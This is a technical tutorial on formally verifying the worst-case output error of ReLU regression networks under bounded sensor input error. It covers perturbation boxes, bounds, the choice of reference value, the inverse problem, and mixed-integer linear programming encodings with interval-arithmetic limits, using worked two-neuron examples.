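# Verifying the Worst-Case Output Error of Regression Neural Networks under Bounded Input Perturbations

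## Regression networks, test error and bounded input error

A regression neural network, or regressor, is a trained network that outputs numerical estimates, such as the temperature of a stream, the fuel left in a tank, or the voltage at an unmetered point on a power grid. Its inputs are usually measurements, which are never exact. An engineer who relies on the estimate may therefore want to know the worst-case output error, written E, which is the largest error the estimate can contain if each input is off by no more than a known amount. Researchers working on aircraft fuel gauging raised this question from 1999 on, and Azimian, Moshtagh and colleagues (2023), in *Analytical Verification of Deep Neural Network Performance*, posed it for a network that estimates grid voltages. Verification tries to answer it with a proof that covers every input within the stated limits, whereas ordinary testing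 covers only the inputs tried.

### What a regressor computes

A network f passes its inputs through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by weights, adds constants called biases, and applies a simple function, the activation, to each result. Strong, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Global Optimization of Objective Functions Represented by ReLU Networks*, set out the step from one layer to the next in essentially this form:

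a = W z + b, then z′ = max(0, a)

Here z holds the numbers from the previous layer, W the weights and b the biases. The function max(0, a) is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. It leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, so a ReLU neuron is either on or off. The last layer of a regressor usually has no ReLU, because an estimate may need to be negative. Training sets the weights and biases, and verification then treats them as constants.

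A network small enough to work by hand has two inputs, two ReLU neurons and one output:

h1 = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1)

h2 = max(0, x1 − x2)

f(x) = 0.5 + 2 h1 − h2

At the input (0.6, 0.5) both neurons are on, each with the value 0.1, and the output is 0.6. While both stay on, the "max" has no effect and the formula simplifies to f(x) = x1 + 3 x2 − 1.5. With only h1 on it becomes 2 x1 + 2 x2 − 1.5, with only h2 on it becomes 0.5 − x1 + x2, and with both off the output is a constant 0.5. Each on-off pattern therefore has its own linear formula, which applies in one region of the input plane. Neighbouring formulas agree where their regions meet, so the output is continuous, although its slope can change abruptly at the boundary.

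That is what "piecewise linear" means, and it holds for every network of weights, biases and ReLUs, however large. Restricting attention to such networks loses little, because they can approximate any continuous function, as Albarghouthi (2021) notes in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*. Piecewise linearity also helps with finding E, since the extremes of a linear function over a flat-sided patch are easy to compute. The difficulty is the number of patches, since sixty ReLU neurons allow up to 2^60 on-off patterns (about a billion billion), although many of them never occur.

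### Error on held-out data

Developers normally judge a regressor on held-out data, meaning cases they kept out of training. Each case pairs an input with a reference value y, the number the output ought to match. For n cases, three summaries are common:

- mean squared error: the average of (f(x) − y)²
- mean relative error: the average of |f(x) − y| / |y|
- largest observed error: the greatest |f(x) − y| among the n cases

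Mean squared error describes typical performance, with extra weight on large errors, and networks are often trained to minimize it. Suppose a regressor estimates stream temperature on 1,000 held-out days and is wrong by 0.1 °C on 999 of them and by 5 °C on one. The mean squared error is about 0.035, and its square root is about 0.19 °C. A network that was wrong by 0.19 °C every day would have about the same mean squared error.

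Mean relative error divides the size of each error by the size of the true value, then averages the results. An error of half a degree is 2.5 percent of 20 °C but 50 percent of 1 °C, and the ratio is undefined at 0 °C, so the measure suits quantities that stay well away from zero.

The largest observed error in the example is 5 °C. Unlike the other summaries, it is an absolute error at a single input, as E is. That makes it the natural figure to compare with a worst case, although it covers only 1,000 inputs.

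### How wrong an input may be

Makers and regulators state a sensor's accuracy as a limit on its error. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM) defines the "maximum permissible measurement error" as the most extreme error, relative to a known reference value, that a specification or regulation permits for an instrument. The International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML, 2022) defines an accuracy class as a class of instruments that meet requirements "intended to keep errors within specified limits".

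On many electrical meters, the class number is the permitted error as a percentage of full scale. A class 0.5 voltmeter with a 100-volt scale may be off by up to 0.5 volts anywhere on that scale, which is 0.5 percent of a 100-volt reading but 2.5 percent of a 20-volt one. If that voltmeter supplies input j of a network, the limit eps_j is 0.5 volts. However, OIML's recommendation R 34 provides for limits on both an instrument's intrinsic error and its complementary error, which is the extra error that outside influences such as heat can add. An eps_j based on the class number alone may therefore be too small in a hot engine bay.

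A limit of this kind does not specify how errors are distributed within it. They may cluster near zero or always sit at one end, and a guarantee that depends only on the limit holds in either case. This allows a clear division of work. *Maximum Resilience of Artificial Neural Networks* (2017) describes the limit as an interface between two design tasks: the guarantee for the network assumes a maximum sensor error, and the sensor designers have to meet it.

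### From sensor limits to a box

The infinity norm is the size of a vector measured by its largest absolute entry:

‖v‖∞ = the maximum over j of |v_j|

The ℓ∞ norm of v = (−1, −2) is 2, the largest absolute value among its entries. The Euclidean length of v, the square root of the summed squares, is √5, or about 2.24.

Let x0 be the nominal input and x a perturbed one. The norm ‖x − x0‖∞ is the largest absolute entry of x − x0, so ‖x − x0‖∞ ≤ eps means that every input may be off by at most eps. Each input j can lie anywhere from eps below its nominal value to eps above it, whatever the others do. The set of all such inputs is called the perturbation box. It is a line segment for one input, a square for two and a cube for three. When sensors differ in quality, each input gets its own eps_j and the box has sides of unequal length.

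Replacing the infinity norm with the Euclidean norm gives a ball instead of a box. With two inputs the difference is small. The ball is a circle of radius eps that touches the middle of each side of the square and covers about 79 percent of its area. It leaves out the corners, where both inputs are near their limits, but a corner is only 1.41 eps from the centre.

With 100 inputs, a corner of the box is 10 eps from the centre, and the ball fills roughly 2 × 10^−70 of the box's volume, so nearly all the inputs that the sensor limits permit lie outside the ball. If the inputs are readings from 100 voltmeters, each accurate to within 0.5 volts, a ball of radius 0.5 volts allows one meter to be off by the full 0.5 volts only if the other 99 are exact. If all 100 are off equally, it allows each an error of only 0.05 volts. No data sheet specifies such a joint limit. A ball that reaches the corners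 needs a radius of 5 volts, which allows a single meter to be off by ten times its limit.

Balls suit other problems, such as Albarghouthi's example of a handwritten digit with one small bright dot added. An infinity-norm limit loose enough to admit the dot also admits images that are entirely black or entirely white, while a Euclidean limit of the same size lets only a few pixels change much. For sensors with separate limits, though, the box is what the specification permits. Using it is somewhat pessimistic, because it includes the corner at which all 100 meters err by the full amount in the most damaging combination of directions, which may almost never happen if their errors are independent.

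The infinity norm is also useful for measuring output error. *Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2022) calls it a natural choice for measuring the mismatch between two controllers with several outputs each. For a regressor with many outputs, it makes E the largest absolute error on any single output.

### Why the answer is a size

Much of the research on network verification concerns classifiers. A perturbation harms a classifier only if it pushes the input across a decision boundary. *Perturbation Analysis of Learning Algorithms* (2018) points out that even the largest possible change in a classifier's raw output might not change the class. Verifying a classifier therefore means proving that the label stays the same over the whole box.

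A regressor has no such boundary, and its output should usually change when its input does. An estimate of stream temperature, for example, should move a little when the measured air temperature moves a little. *Adversarial Attacks, Regression, and Numerical Stability Regularization* (2018) objects to borrowing defences from classification for this reason, since those defences aim for no change in output when the input changes slightly. *Assessment of Neural Networks for Stream-Water-Temperature Prediction* (2021) uses a variant of DeepPoly to bound the prediction error near each input, because many verification tools supported only classifiers. DeepPoly computes an interval containing every possible output.

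Adding a tolerance makes verification a yes-or-no question again. *Verifying Robustness of Gradient Boosted Models* (2019), which concerns a different kind of model, defines robustness for a classifier using only a limit on the input change, but for a regressor it also requires a limit on the acceptable output change. This second limit has to come from the application, because it can't be derived from the trained network. The yes-or-no answer is also coarse, since a proof that the error never exceeds 2 °C doesn't show whether the true worst case is 1.9 °C or 0.1 °C.

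Strong and colleagues distinguish checking whether a violation exists from finding the largest error within given bounds. In their example of a network that steers a car from camera images, a useful answer is the largest angle by which the wheel could mistakenly turn if each pixel is wrong by at most 5 percent. *Cauchy-Schwarz Divergence Information Bottleneck for Regression* (2024) applies the same idea to attacks. Because regression has "no natural margins", the adversarial input is the permitted point that produces the largest output deviation.

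### Bounds, soundness and completeness

Finding E exactly can take a lot of computation, so methods often compute lower and upper bounds on it instead. A lower bound is an error that some input in the box produces. An upper bound is a value that the error provably cannot exceed for any input in the box.

The two-neuron network above illustrates both. Let the nominal input be (0.6, 0.5), let each input be off by at most 0.1, and take the unperturbed output, 0.6, as the reference value. The input (0.7, 0.5) gives an output of 0.7, so E is at least 0.1. An upper bound comes from considering each neuron separately. Over the box, h1 and h2 each lie between 0 and 0.3, so the output lies between 0.2 and 1.1, and E is at most 0.5. The true value of E is 0.4, at the corner (0.7, 0.6), where the output is 1.0. The upper bound is loose because an output of 1.1 would need both h1 = 0.3 and h2 = 0, which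 no input in the box produces.

Lower bounds on the worst-case error are easy to find in principle, since any permitted input gives one. *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (2021) notes the same for minimisation problems, where any permitted input gives an upper bound instead. Proving an upper bound on the worst-case error requires an argument that covers infinitely many inputs at once, and most of the work in verification goes into this.

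A method is sound if it never proves a false bound, and complete if it settles every query given enough time. *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) uses similar definitions. The neuron-by-neuron calculation is sound but incomplete. It proves that the error stays within 0.55, but it can't determine whether the error stays within 0.45, which is true, or within 0.35, which is false. A complete method would refute the 0.35 bound by producing an input that violates it, such as (0.7, 0.6).

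Papers define "complete" differently. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) calls an algorithm complete if it confirms every true property. Strong and colleagues require only that a property is violated whenever the algorithm reports a violation, so an algorithm that never reports anything is complete by their definition.

Exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method handles every case in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the network. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes the field's annual competition, in which every query has a time limit. A set of 100 queries might allow 3.6 minutes for each. A correct answer earns 10 points, a timeout or an "unknown" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150. The scoring therefore penalizes unsoundness far more than incompleteness,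 which is the right priority for anyone who means to rely on the result.

Under such limits, a complete method can leave queries unresolved. *E-Globe* (2026) presents a verifier that is formally incomplete but resolves nearly all the instances in its tests. For a regressor, an unfinished run still gives a range that must contain E, provided the method reports both its lower and upper bounds.

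## Stating the worst-case error as an optimisation problem

For a trained network f and a nominal input x0, the worst-case output error is the solution to this problem:

E = the maximum over x of ‖f(x) − y‖∞

subject to |x_j − x0_j| ≤ eps_j for every input j

The constraints describe the perturbation box. Only x varies, and the reference value y is constant for now. Azimian and colleagues pose the problem this way for their grid-voltage estimator. They first write it with an unspecified norm, then choose the infinity norm so that the result bounds the error on every estimated voltage.

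### A worked network

Another two-neuron network serves as the worked example:

f(x) = 2 max(0, x1 − x2) + max(0, x1 + x2 − 1)

Let x0 be (0.5, 0.5), let each input be off by at most 0.1, and let y be 0.05. At x0 both neurons receive zero, so the output is 0. The nominal error, the error before any perturbation, is 0.05.

If a and b are the errors in x1 and x2, the output is 2 max(0, a − b) + max(0, a + b), which can't be negative. It is also at most 2(|a − b| + |a + b|), which equals four times the larger of |a| and |b|. Since |a| and |b| are at most 0.1, the output is at most 0.4. The input (0.6, 0.4) produces exactly 0.4, so the output ranges from 0 to 0.4 over the box. The value in that range furthest from 0.05 is 0.4, so E is 0.35, seven times the nominal error.

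### From one norm to 2M problems

Suppose the network has M outputs, with f_i for output i and y_i for its reference value. The norm ‖f(x) − y‖∞ is the largest of the M absolute errors, so E is a maximum over inputs x and also over outputs i. The order of two maxima makes no difference. One can therefore find the worst error on each output separately and keep the largest:

E = max over i of ( max over x of |f_i(x) − y_i| )

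The absolute value still stands in the way, because it bends at zero. But |a| is just the larger of a and −a, so the worst error on output i is either the furthest that output rises above y_i or the furthest it falls below. If u_i and l_i are the largest and smallest values of output i over the box, then

E_i = the larger of u_i − y_i and y_i − l_i

Each output needs one maximisation, for u_i, and one minimisation, for l_i. That makes 2M one-sided problems, and E is the largest of the resulting E_i. A routine that can only maximise can solve them all, since the minimum of f_i is minus the maximum of −f_i. Wong, Schneider and colleagues (2020) get both ends of the interval this way in *Neural Network Virtual Sensors for Fuel Injection Quantities with Provable Performance Specifications*, for a network that estimates how much fuel an engine has received.

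The number of problems can grow large. The larger of the two grids that Azimian and colleagues study has 1,944 phase voltages to estimate. If each has a magnitude and an angle, there are 3,888 outputs and 7,776 one-sided problems for every operating condition. The problems are independent, so the researchers group the nodes into clusters and solve the clusters in parallel.

Another option is to solve fewer, more complicated problems. *Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming* shows that a single mixed-integer program can encode the whole infinity norm and return E directly. Sidrane, Katz and colleagues (2022) encode only the absolute value and solve one problem per output in *Verifying Inverse Model Neural Networks*. Their example is a network that estimates a robot's position in a room from its measured distances to two beacons. The largest errors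 are 3.95 feet in one direction and 3.96 feet in the other, so the infinity-norm error is 3.96 feet.

The 2M version keeps the sign of each error. The network in the worked example can overestimate by up to 0.35 but underestimate by at most 0.05. A single value of E hides this difference, which matters a good deal for an aircraft fuel gauge.

### Why the problem is not convex

An optimisation problem is convex if it minimises a bowl-shaped function, or maximises a dome-shaped one, over a region with no dents or holes. Every local optimum of such a problem is also global, so a search that keeps improving can't get stuck at a worse solution. The perturbation box meets the condition on the region, but finding the worst-case error means maximising a bowl-shaped function, the size of the error, rather than minimising it.

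This happens even without ReLUs. Take f(x) = x with a reference value of 0, and let x range from −1 to 2. The error |x| has a peak of 1 at x = −1 and a peak of 2 at x = 2. A search that starts at −0.5 and moves uphill stops at x = −1 and returns 1 instead of 2. A linear network with many inputs and outputs can have many such peaks.

Knauer, König and Werner (2013), in *Fixed Parameter Complexity and Approximability of Norm Maximization*, treat the general case of maximising a norm over a flat-sided region. It is a convex maximisation problem, which is usually bad news, but the infinity norm is an exception: linear programming solves it in polynomial time. The reason is the separation above. For a linear network each one-sided problem has a linear objective, and the box makes it easier still. *On Integer Programming for the Binarized Neural Network Verification Problem* (2025) gives the rule,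 for weights of 1, −1 and 0. To maximise a weighted sum, move each input with a positive weight to its upper limit and each input with a negative weight to its lower limit. With W_ij for the weight from input j to output i, the result is

u_i = f_i(x0) + the sum over j of |W_ij| eps_j

and l_i is the same with a minus sign. Finding E for a linear network therefore takes little more than adding up its weights.

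Other ways of combining the output errors lack this convenience. Consider a linear network with three inputs, each between −1 and 1, outputs x1 − x2, x2 − x3 and x3 − x1, and reference values of zero. Each output has a maximum magnitude of 2, so the worst-case infinity-norm error is 2. The largest sum of the absolute errors is 4, reached at (1, −1, 1). It falls short of 6 because no input gives all three outputs a magnitude of 2 at once.

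In *Matrix P-norms are NP-hard to approximate if p ≠ 1, 2, ∞*, Hendrickx and Olshevsky (2009) use networks of this type to show that the total is hard to maximise in general. Each input corresponds to a dot, and each output to a line joining two dots. Because the total error is convex, it reaches its maximum at a corner of the box, where every input is 1 or −1. A line then contributes 2 if its ends have opposite signs and nothing if they match. Maximising the total therefore means dividing the dots into two groups with as many lines as possible between them, which is the NP-hard maximum-cut problem. The same argument covers every p-norm with a finite rational p, including the Euclidean norm, and rules out even close approximation in polynomial time unless P equals NP.

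This difficulty arises only when the weights have mixed signs. If no weight is negative, setting every input to its upper limit maximises all the outputs at once. *Approximating q → p Norms of Non-Negative Matrices in Nearly-Linear Time* (2025) uses the absence of negative entries to approximate a wider family of norms, and restates that the general problem is NP-hard.

Separation removes only part of the difficulty for ReLU networks. In the worked network, both neurons feed the output with positive weights, so f is convex and reaches its maximum at one of the box's four corners. With 100 inputs, the box has 2^100 corners, too many to check. A negative output weight can also move the maximum inside the box. For example, −max(0, x) − max(0, −x) is largest at x = 0. Each one-sided problem over a ReLU network therefore still needs its own solution method, such as mixed-integer linear programming.

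### Choosing the reference value

So far y has been a constant, but researchers disagree about what a perturbed output should match. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, found three different comparisons in work on classifiers, and they note that all three extend to other measures of error. For a regressor, the candidates are:

- the network's own unperturbed output, f(x0), which gives the output deviation
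- the true value at the nominal input x0
- the true value at the perturbed input x, which changes as x does

The choice of reference value can change the worst-case error a great deal. Suppose the true value of the quantity that the worked network estimates is g(x) = 0.05 + x1 − x2, which equals 0.05 at x0. The worst-case error is 0.4 when measured from the network's own output of 0 at x0, 0.35 when measured from the true value at x0, and 0.15 when measured from g(x). The last of these occurs, for example, at (0.6, 0.4), where the network's output is 0.4 and the true value is 0.25.

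Whether y is the true value at x0 or at the perturbed input should depend on what the perturbation represents. If a sensor misreads the temperature of a stream, the stream is unchanged, and the right answer is still the true value at x0. *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions* (2025) describes this setting, with errors in the inputs but y unchanged, as common in prediction. If the stream really has warmed, the right answer changes too, and comparing the output with the old value would penalise the network for being correct. The subject here is bounded sensor error, so y means the true value at x0 unless otherwise stated.

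With that choice, even a regressor that computed g exactly would have a worst-case error of 0.2 in this box, because errors in its inputs would pass through to its output. E thus combines the network's own mistakes with the sensitivity of g, and better training can't remove that sensitivity without making the network wrong somewhere else. A useless network that always returned 0.05 would have an E of zero at this x0.

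Diochnos and colleagues recommend the true value at the perturbed input as the default reference for classifiers, since only that comparison guarantees that the perturbed answer is wrong. All three comparisons agree if the network is right at x0 and the truth stays the same nearby, which is plausible for a photograph of a cat but rarely true of a regression problem. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) raises the practical objection that perturbed points usually have no labels. Using the true value at those points requires a model of the truth over the whole box, such as the sensor physics that Sidrane and colleagues build into their problem.

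A constant reference requires much less, only one true value for each nominal input. Azimian and colleagues take these values from simulated power flows, which supply both the exact inputs and voltages. With field data, y would itself be a measurement and could contain error, but an error of 0.01 in y changes E by at most 0.01.

### Output deviation plus nominal error

Output deviation needs no true values at all, and a simple argument connects it to E. For any x in the box, add and subtract f(x0) inside the error, then apply the triangle inequality:

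|f(x) − y| ≤ |f(x) − f(x0)| + |f(x0) − y|

The last term doesn't depend on x. Taking the maximum over the box on both sides gives

E ≤ D + e0

where D is the output deviation and e0 the nominal error. Starting instead from f(x) − f(x0), and adding and subtracting y, gives D ≤ E + e0. So E always lies between D − e0 and D + e0. With several outputs the argument is the same, with infinity norms in place of absolute values.

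For the worked network, D is 0.4 and e0 is 0.05, so E lies between 0.35 and 0.45. Its actual value is 0.35, because the unperturbed output is too low and perturbations can only raise it, so the first 0.05 of any rise brings it closer to y. If y were −0.05 instead, D and e0 would add up and E would be 0.45.

In a linear model they always add up, because perturbations within a box can move the output equally far in either direction. *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression* (2022) shows that, with the same limit eps on every input, the worst-case error is exactly the nominal error plus eps times the sum of the absolute weights. For g, this gives 0 + 0.1 × (1 + 1) = 0.2, as found above.

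Adding e0, the nominal error at that particular x0, to a verified value of D therefore gives a verified upper bound on E that is too high by at most 2 e0. Using the average held-out test error instead would break the guarantee at any input where the network does worse than average.

*Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property* (2021) calls a limit on D standard robustness. It also defines a stronger condition, Lipschitz robustness, under which the output may change by at most L times the change in the input. The worked network satisfies this condition around x0 with L = 4, which gives D ≤ 0.4 when eps is 0.1. A network whose output jumped by 0.3 after an input change of 0.01, then stayed flat, would also keep D below 0.4, but it would fail the Lipschitz condition because L = 4 allows a change of only 0.04 at that distance. *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control*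 (2025) makes the same comparison when it checks a drone's controller around each training point: any violation of the standard condition also violates the matching Lipschitz condition, but the reverse does not hold.

### Squared and relative error

Once the output interval from l to u is known, other error measures follow without further optimisation. Wong and colleagues use this bound for squared error:

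the maximum over x of (f(x) − y)² ≤ the larger of (l − y)² and (u − y)²

The two sides are equal if l and u are the exact extremes, and the right-hand side is still a valid upper bound if they are only safe estimates. For the worked network, the two squares are 0.0025 and 0.1225, so the worst squared error is 0.1225, which is 0.35 squared. Dividing the absolute error by |y| gives the relative error, which here is 0.35 / 0.05, or 700 percent, compared with 100 percent at the nominal input.

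Wong and colleagues summarise a test set by averaging the worst-case relative errors of its cases, each under its own most damaging perturbation. This average is an upper bound on the set's mean relative error under any permitted perturbations, but the error on a single case may be far higher.

With several outputs, adding up the worst squared error of each can overstate the true maximum. In the three-output example, each squared error can reach 4, for a total of 12, but the true maximum is 8. Bounding f and the reference g separately can also overstate the error when g varies with the input. In the worked box, f ranges from 0 to 0.4 and g from −0.15 to 0.25. Those intervals allow an error of 0.55, but the true maximum is 0.15 because f and g tend to rise together. A tight answer requires optimising f(x) − g(x) directly.

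### The inverse problem

An engineer may know how much output error is tolerable and want to know how good the sensors must be. This reverses the problem:

δ_min(β) = the smallest δ for which some x satisfies |x_j − x0_j| ≤ δ for every j and ‖f(x) − y‖∞ ≥ β

Azimian and colleagues call this trustworthiness verification and use "robustness" for the original problem. Research on classifiers had already produced versions of trustworthiness verification. *Maximum Resilience of Artificial Neural Networks* defines the largest perturbation that a classifier tolerates, measured by the sum of the absolute input errors, and seeks one value for all the inputs that the network confidently assigns to a class. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, find the smallest perturbation that changes a classifier's answer, two to three orders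 of magnitude faster than earlier verifiers. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) examines how far an input can move, in Euclidean distance, before the output of a smoothed regressor strays too far from its unperturbed value. A smoothed regressor averages a network's outputs over random noise added to the input.

As before, the output condition splits into cases. An error of at least β means that some output is at least β above or below its reference value. With M outputs, this gives 2M cases, and δ_min is the smallest solution among them. Some cases may have no solution. For example, the output of the network in the worked example is never negative, so no perturbation can make it underestimate a reference value of 0.05 by more than 0.05.

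Enlarging the box can only add inputs, so E never falls as the limit grows. The error can therefore reach β within a limit of eps exactly when δ_min(β) ≤ eps. Azimian and colleagues apply this test: if δ_min exceeds the permitted measurement error for every operating condition they examine, the estimation error stays below β in all of them.

For the worked network, the output deviation is four times the limit, and the rest follows from the output interval:

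| Limit on each input | Output deviation | Worst-case error E |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 0.0125 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.025 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 0.0375 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.35 |

An output deviation of 0.1 requires a perturbation of 0.025, for instance at (0.525, 0.475). An error of 0.1 requires 0.0375, so the choice of reference value matters in this direction too. In the table, E stays at 0.05 for perturbations from 0 to 0.025, so δ_min jumps at an error of 0.05. That error requires no perturbation, but any larger error requires a perturbation of more than 0.025.

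A single answer to either problem bounds the answer to the other, but it doesn't give the whole curve. Knowing that E is 0.35 at a limit of 0.1 proves that an error of 0.5 needs a perturbation larger than 0.1, but doesn't give the size needed, which is 0.1375. Bisection can approximate this value by repeatedly testing the middle of an interval and keeping the half that contains the answer. Ten tests narrow the interval about a thousandfold. Strong and colleagues describe bisection with a yes-or-no verifier as the obvious approach to both problems, but find it wasteful because successive tests repeat much of the same work. They build the optimisation into the verifier instead.

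### Scaled inputs and unequal limits

Most networks take scaled inputs. A common method subtracts the smallest value of input j in the training data and divides by the width of its range, so that the scaled values run from 0 to 1. The limit needs the same division:

scaled eps_j = eps_j / (max_j − min_j)

Suppose a voltage varies between 0.95 and 1.05 of its rated value, and the meter may be off by 0.0005 on that scale. Dividing by the range's width of 0.1 gives a scaled limit of 0.005. Entering 0.0005 instead would verify a box ten times too narrow in that direction, and the guarantee would not cover the meter's full error range. If the outputs are scaled too, multiplying E by the width of the output's range converts it back to physical units.

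Wong and colleagues set a limit of 1 percent for each reading from one sensor and 0.1 percent for another. They also clip the perturbed inputs to the range from 0 to 1, so an input at 0.005 with a limit of 0.01 can vary only between 0 and 0.015. The region is still a box, although x0 is no longer at its centre. Clipping is safe if the real system also clips its readings. Otherwise it excludes inputs that could reach the network.

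Azimian and colleagues derive error limits of 0.05 percent on each magnitude and 0.025 degrees on each angle from a single accuracy specification, a total vector error of at most 0.05 percent. Total vector error is the distance between the measured and true phasors (a phasor combines a magnitude and an angle) as a share of the true magnitude. The separate limits form a box that only approximates this specification. When both errors are at their maximum, the total vector error is about 0.066 percent, more than the specification permits. The box also excludes some readings that meet the specification, such as one with an exact magnitude and an angle error of almost 0.029 degrees.

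Unequal limits also complicate the inverse problem, because a single δ would have to apply to degrees and volts alike. A convenient fix is to find the smallest t for which errors of up to t × eps_j on every input can produce an output error of β. If t is greater than 1, the existing sensors are good enough. For the network in the worked example and β = 0.1, t is 0.375, so both sensors would need to be about 2.7 times as accurate.

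Separate limits can also show which sensor is worth improving. Reducing the limit on x2 from 0.1 to 0.02, with the limit on x1 unchanged, lowers the worked network's E from 0.35 to 0.27. Making the same reduction to the limit on x1 instead lowers E to 0.19.

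## Exact solution by mixed-integer linear programming

Each one-sided problem is to find the largest or smallest value of one output over the perturbation box. Everything in the problem is linear except the ReLUs, which a mixed-integer linear program (MILP) can represent exactly. A MILP has a linear objective and linear constraints, but some of its variables must be whole numbers. Representing the ReLUs requires only one such variable per ReLU, restricted to 0 or 1. General-purpose solvers such as Gurobi, which Azimian and colleagues use, can then find the optimum and prove that no input in the box gives a more extreme output.

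### Encoding one ReLU

Let a be the input to a neuron and h = max(0, a) its output. Suppose that L ≤ a ≤ U for every x in the box, where L < 0 < U. Let r be 1 when the neuron is on and 0 when it is off.

Two inequalities hold in both states:

h ≥ 0

h ≥ a

They stop h from being smaller than the true output but allow it to be larger. What is missing is a cap of 0 when the neuron is off and a cap of a when it is on. Each cap must apply in one state only, which is the purpose of the limits:

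h ≤ U r

h ≤ a − L (1 − r)

When r = 0, the caps on h are 0 and a − L. Since a is at least L, the second cap is never negative and is therefore redundant, so h must be 0. When r = 1, the caps are U and a. Since a is at most U, the cap U is redundant, and h ≥ a then forces h to equal a.

The constraints prevent the solver from putting a neuron in the wrong state. If a is 0.1, setting r = 0 would require h to be both at most 0 and at least 0.1, which is impossible. If a is exactly 0, both states are allowed and both give h = 0.

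Tjeng and colleagues prove that the four inequalities are equivalent to the ReLU, and Azimian and colleagues adopt them. *Maximum Resilience of Artificial Neural Networks* gives an earlier formulation with six inequalities, two of them redundant. That formulation uses a single large constant M for both limits, so that a lies between −M and M, a standard integer programming technique called the "big-M" method.

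For the worked network of the previous section, the whole program is:

maximise 2 h1 + h2

subject to 0.4 ≤ x1 ≤ 0.6 and 0.4 ≤ x2 ≤ 0.6

a1 = x1 − x2 and a2 = x1 + x2 − 1

the four inequalities for each neuron, with r1 and r2 equal to 0 or 1

In a deeper network, linear equations relate a in each layer to the outputs h of the previous layer. Encoding 60 neurons takes at most 60 binary variables and 240 inequalities. All 2M one-sided problems for a given box share these constraints and differ only in the objective.

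Limits that are too narrow make the result unsound. In the worked network, a1 can reach 0.2. If someone entered U = 0.1 for that neuron by mistake, the inequalities would keep a1 at or below 0.1 and exclude part of the box. The solver would then return a maximum of 0.3 instead of 0.4, with no warning. In *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour*, Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis (2019) apply the same encoding to networks that classify the state of a power grid as safe or unsafe. They require limits wide enough never to bind and otherwise as tight as possible.

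### Limits from interval arithmetic

Interval arithmetic, the neuron-by-neuron calculation used earlier, is the cheapest way to get safe limits. Suppose a neuron computes a = b + the sum over j of w_j z_j, and each z_j lies between lo_j and hi_j. Then

U = b + the sum over j of the larger of w_j lo_j and w_j hi_j

L = b + the sum over j of the smaller of w_j lo_j and w_j hi_j

This applies the earlier rule for linear networks to a single neuron. After the ReLU, the neuron's output lies between max(0, L) and max(0, U). These bounds serve as lo and hi for the next layer, and the same step is repeated for each layer up to the network's output.

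In the worked network, x1 − x2 is at most 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 and at least −0.2, and x1 + x2 − 1 has the same limits. Each ReLU output therefore lies between 0 and 0.2, which gives an upper bound of 2 × 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.6 on the network's output, compared with a true maximum of 0.4.

The limits on a1 and a2 are exact because the inputs can vary independently. The ranges become imprecise at the next step, because h1 reaches 0.2 only at (0.6, 0.4), where h2 is 0. In a deep network this happens at every layer, and the ranges tend to widen from one layer to the next.

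The limits also depend on the input range used to calculate them. Azimian and colleagues' published formulas start from the full range of the scaled inputs, 0 to 1, instead of the perturbation box. When the size of the box is known, this makes the limits looser than necessary. For the worked network, they would be −1 and 1 on both neurons, which is five times too wide. These limits are safe as long as the box stays inside the full range, but a nominal reading at the top of its range could exceed 1 once perturbed. They also suit the inverse problem, where the size of the box is a variable and the limits must hold for the largest box the solver may consider.

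### Batch normalisation

Many networks, including the grid-voltage estimator, also contain batch normalisation, which rescales the output of each neuron. During training it uses the mean and variance of the current batch of examples. At inference, when the trained network is in use, it uses stored values of both. The normalised output is

γ (h − μ) / √(v + c) + β

where μ is the stored mean, v the stored variance, c a small constant, and γ and β numbers set in training. None of these depends on x. The formula is therefore an affine map, s h + t, with

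s = γ / √(v + c) and t = β − s μ

The affine operation s h + t needs no binary variable. We can even remove it from the program, since applying a weight w to it gives w(s h + t) = (w s)h + w t, which is a weight w s on h plus a constant w t.

The limits must also pass through the normalisation map, and a negative γ swaps the lower and upper limits. Suppose h lies between 0 and 0.2, with s = −2 and t = 0.5. The normalised output is 0.5 when h is 0 and 0.1 when h is 0.2, so its lower limit comes from the upper limit on h. If a neuron in the next layer subtracts 0.3 from this value, its input ranges from −0.2 to 0.2, so it can be on or off. Skipping the normalisation step would give a range from −0.3 to −0.1 and the false conclusion that the neuron is always off.

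Azimian and colleagues include batch normalisation in the network's equations, but their printed formulas for the limits omit it between one ReLU layer and the next. If their code follows those formulas, some limits could be too narrow and the resulting maximum too low. Merging the normalisation into the next layer's weights before computing any limits avoids the problem, because interval arithmetic already handles negative weights.

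Batch normalisation can also make the program much smaller. Azimian and colleagues needed two hidden layers of 30 neurons (60 binary variables) with it, but eight layers of 500 (4,000 binary variables) for similar accuracy without it.

### The triangle relaxation

Solvers can't handle the binary variables directly, so they first let r take any value from 0 to 1. This gives an ordinary linear program, which they can solve quickly. The linear program allows every feasible solution of the original problem and some infeasible ones, so its maximum is an upper bound on the true maximum.

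For a single neuron, the effect is easy to work out. The cap U r rises as r increases, while the cap a − L (1 − r) falls, because L is negative. The most permissive choice of r is where they meet:

r = (a − L) / (U − L)

At that value both caps become

h ≤ U (a − L) / (U − L)

This is the straight line from (L, 0) to (U, U) on a graph of h against a. Together with h ≥ 0 and h ≥ a, it encloses a triangle whose two lower sides are the ReLU. Tjeng and colleagues note that this triangle is the smallest convex region containing the ReLU when only the limits on a are known. When a comes from several inputs with known ranges, further constraints can shrink the region.

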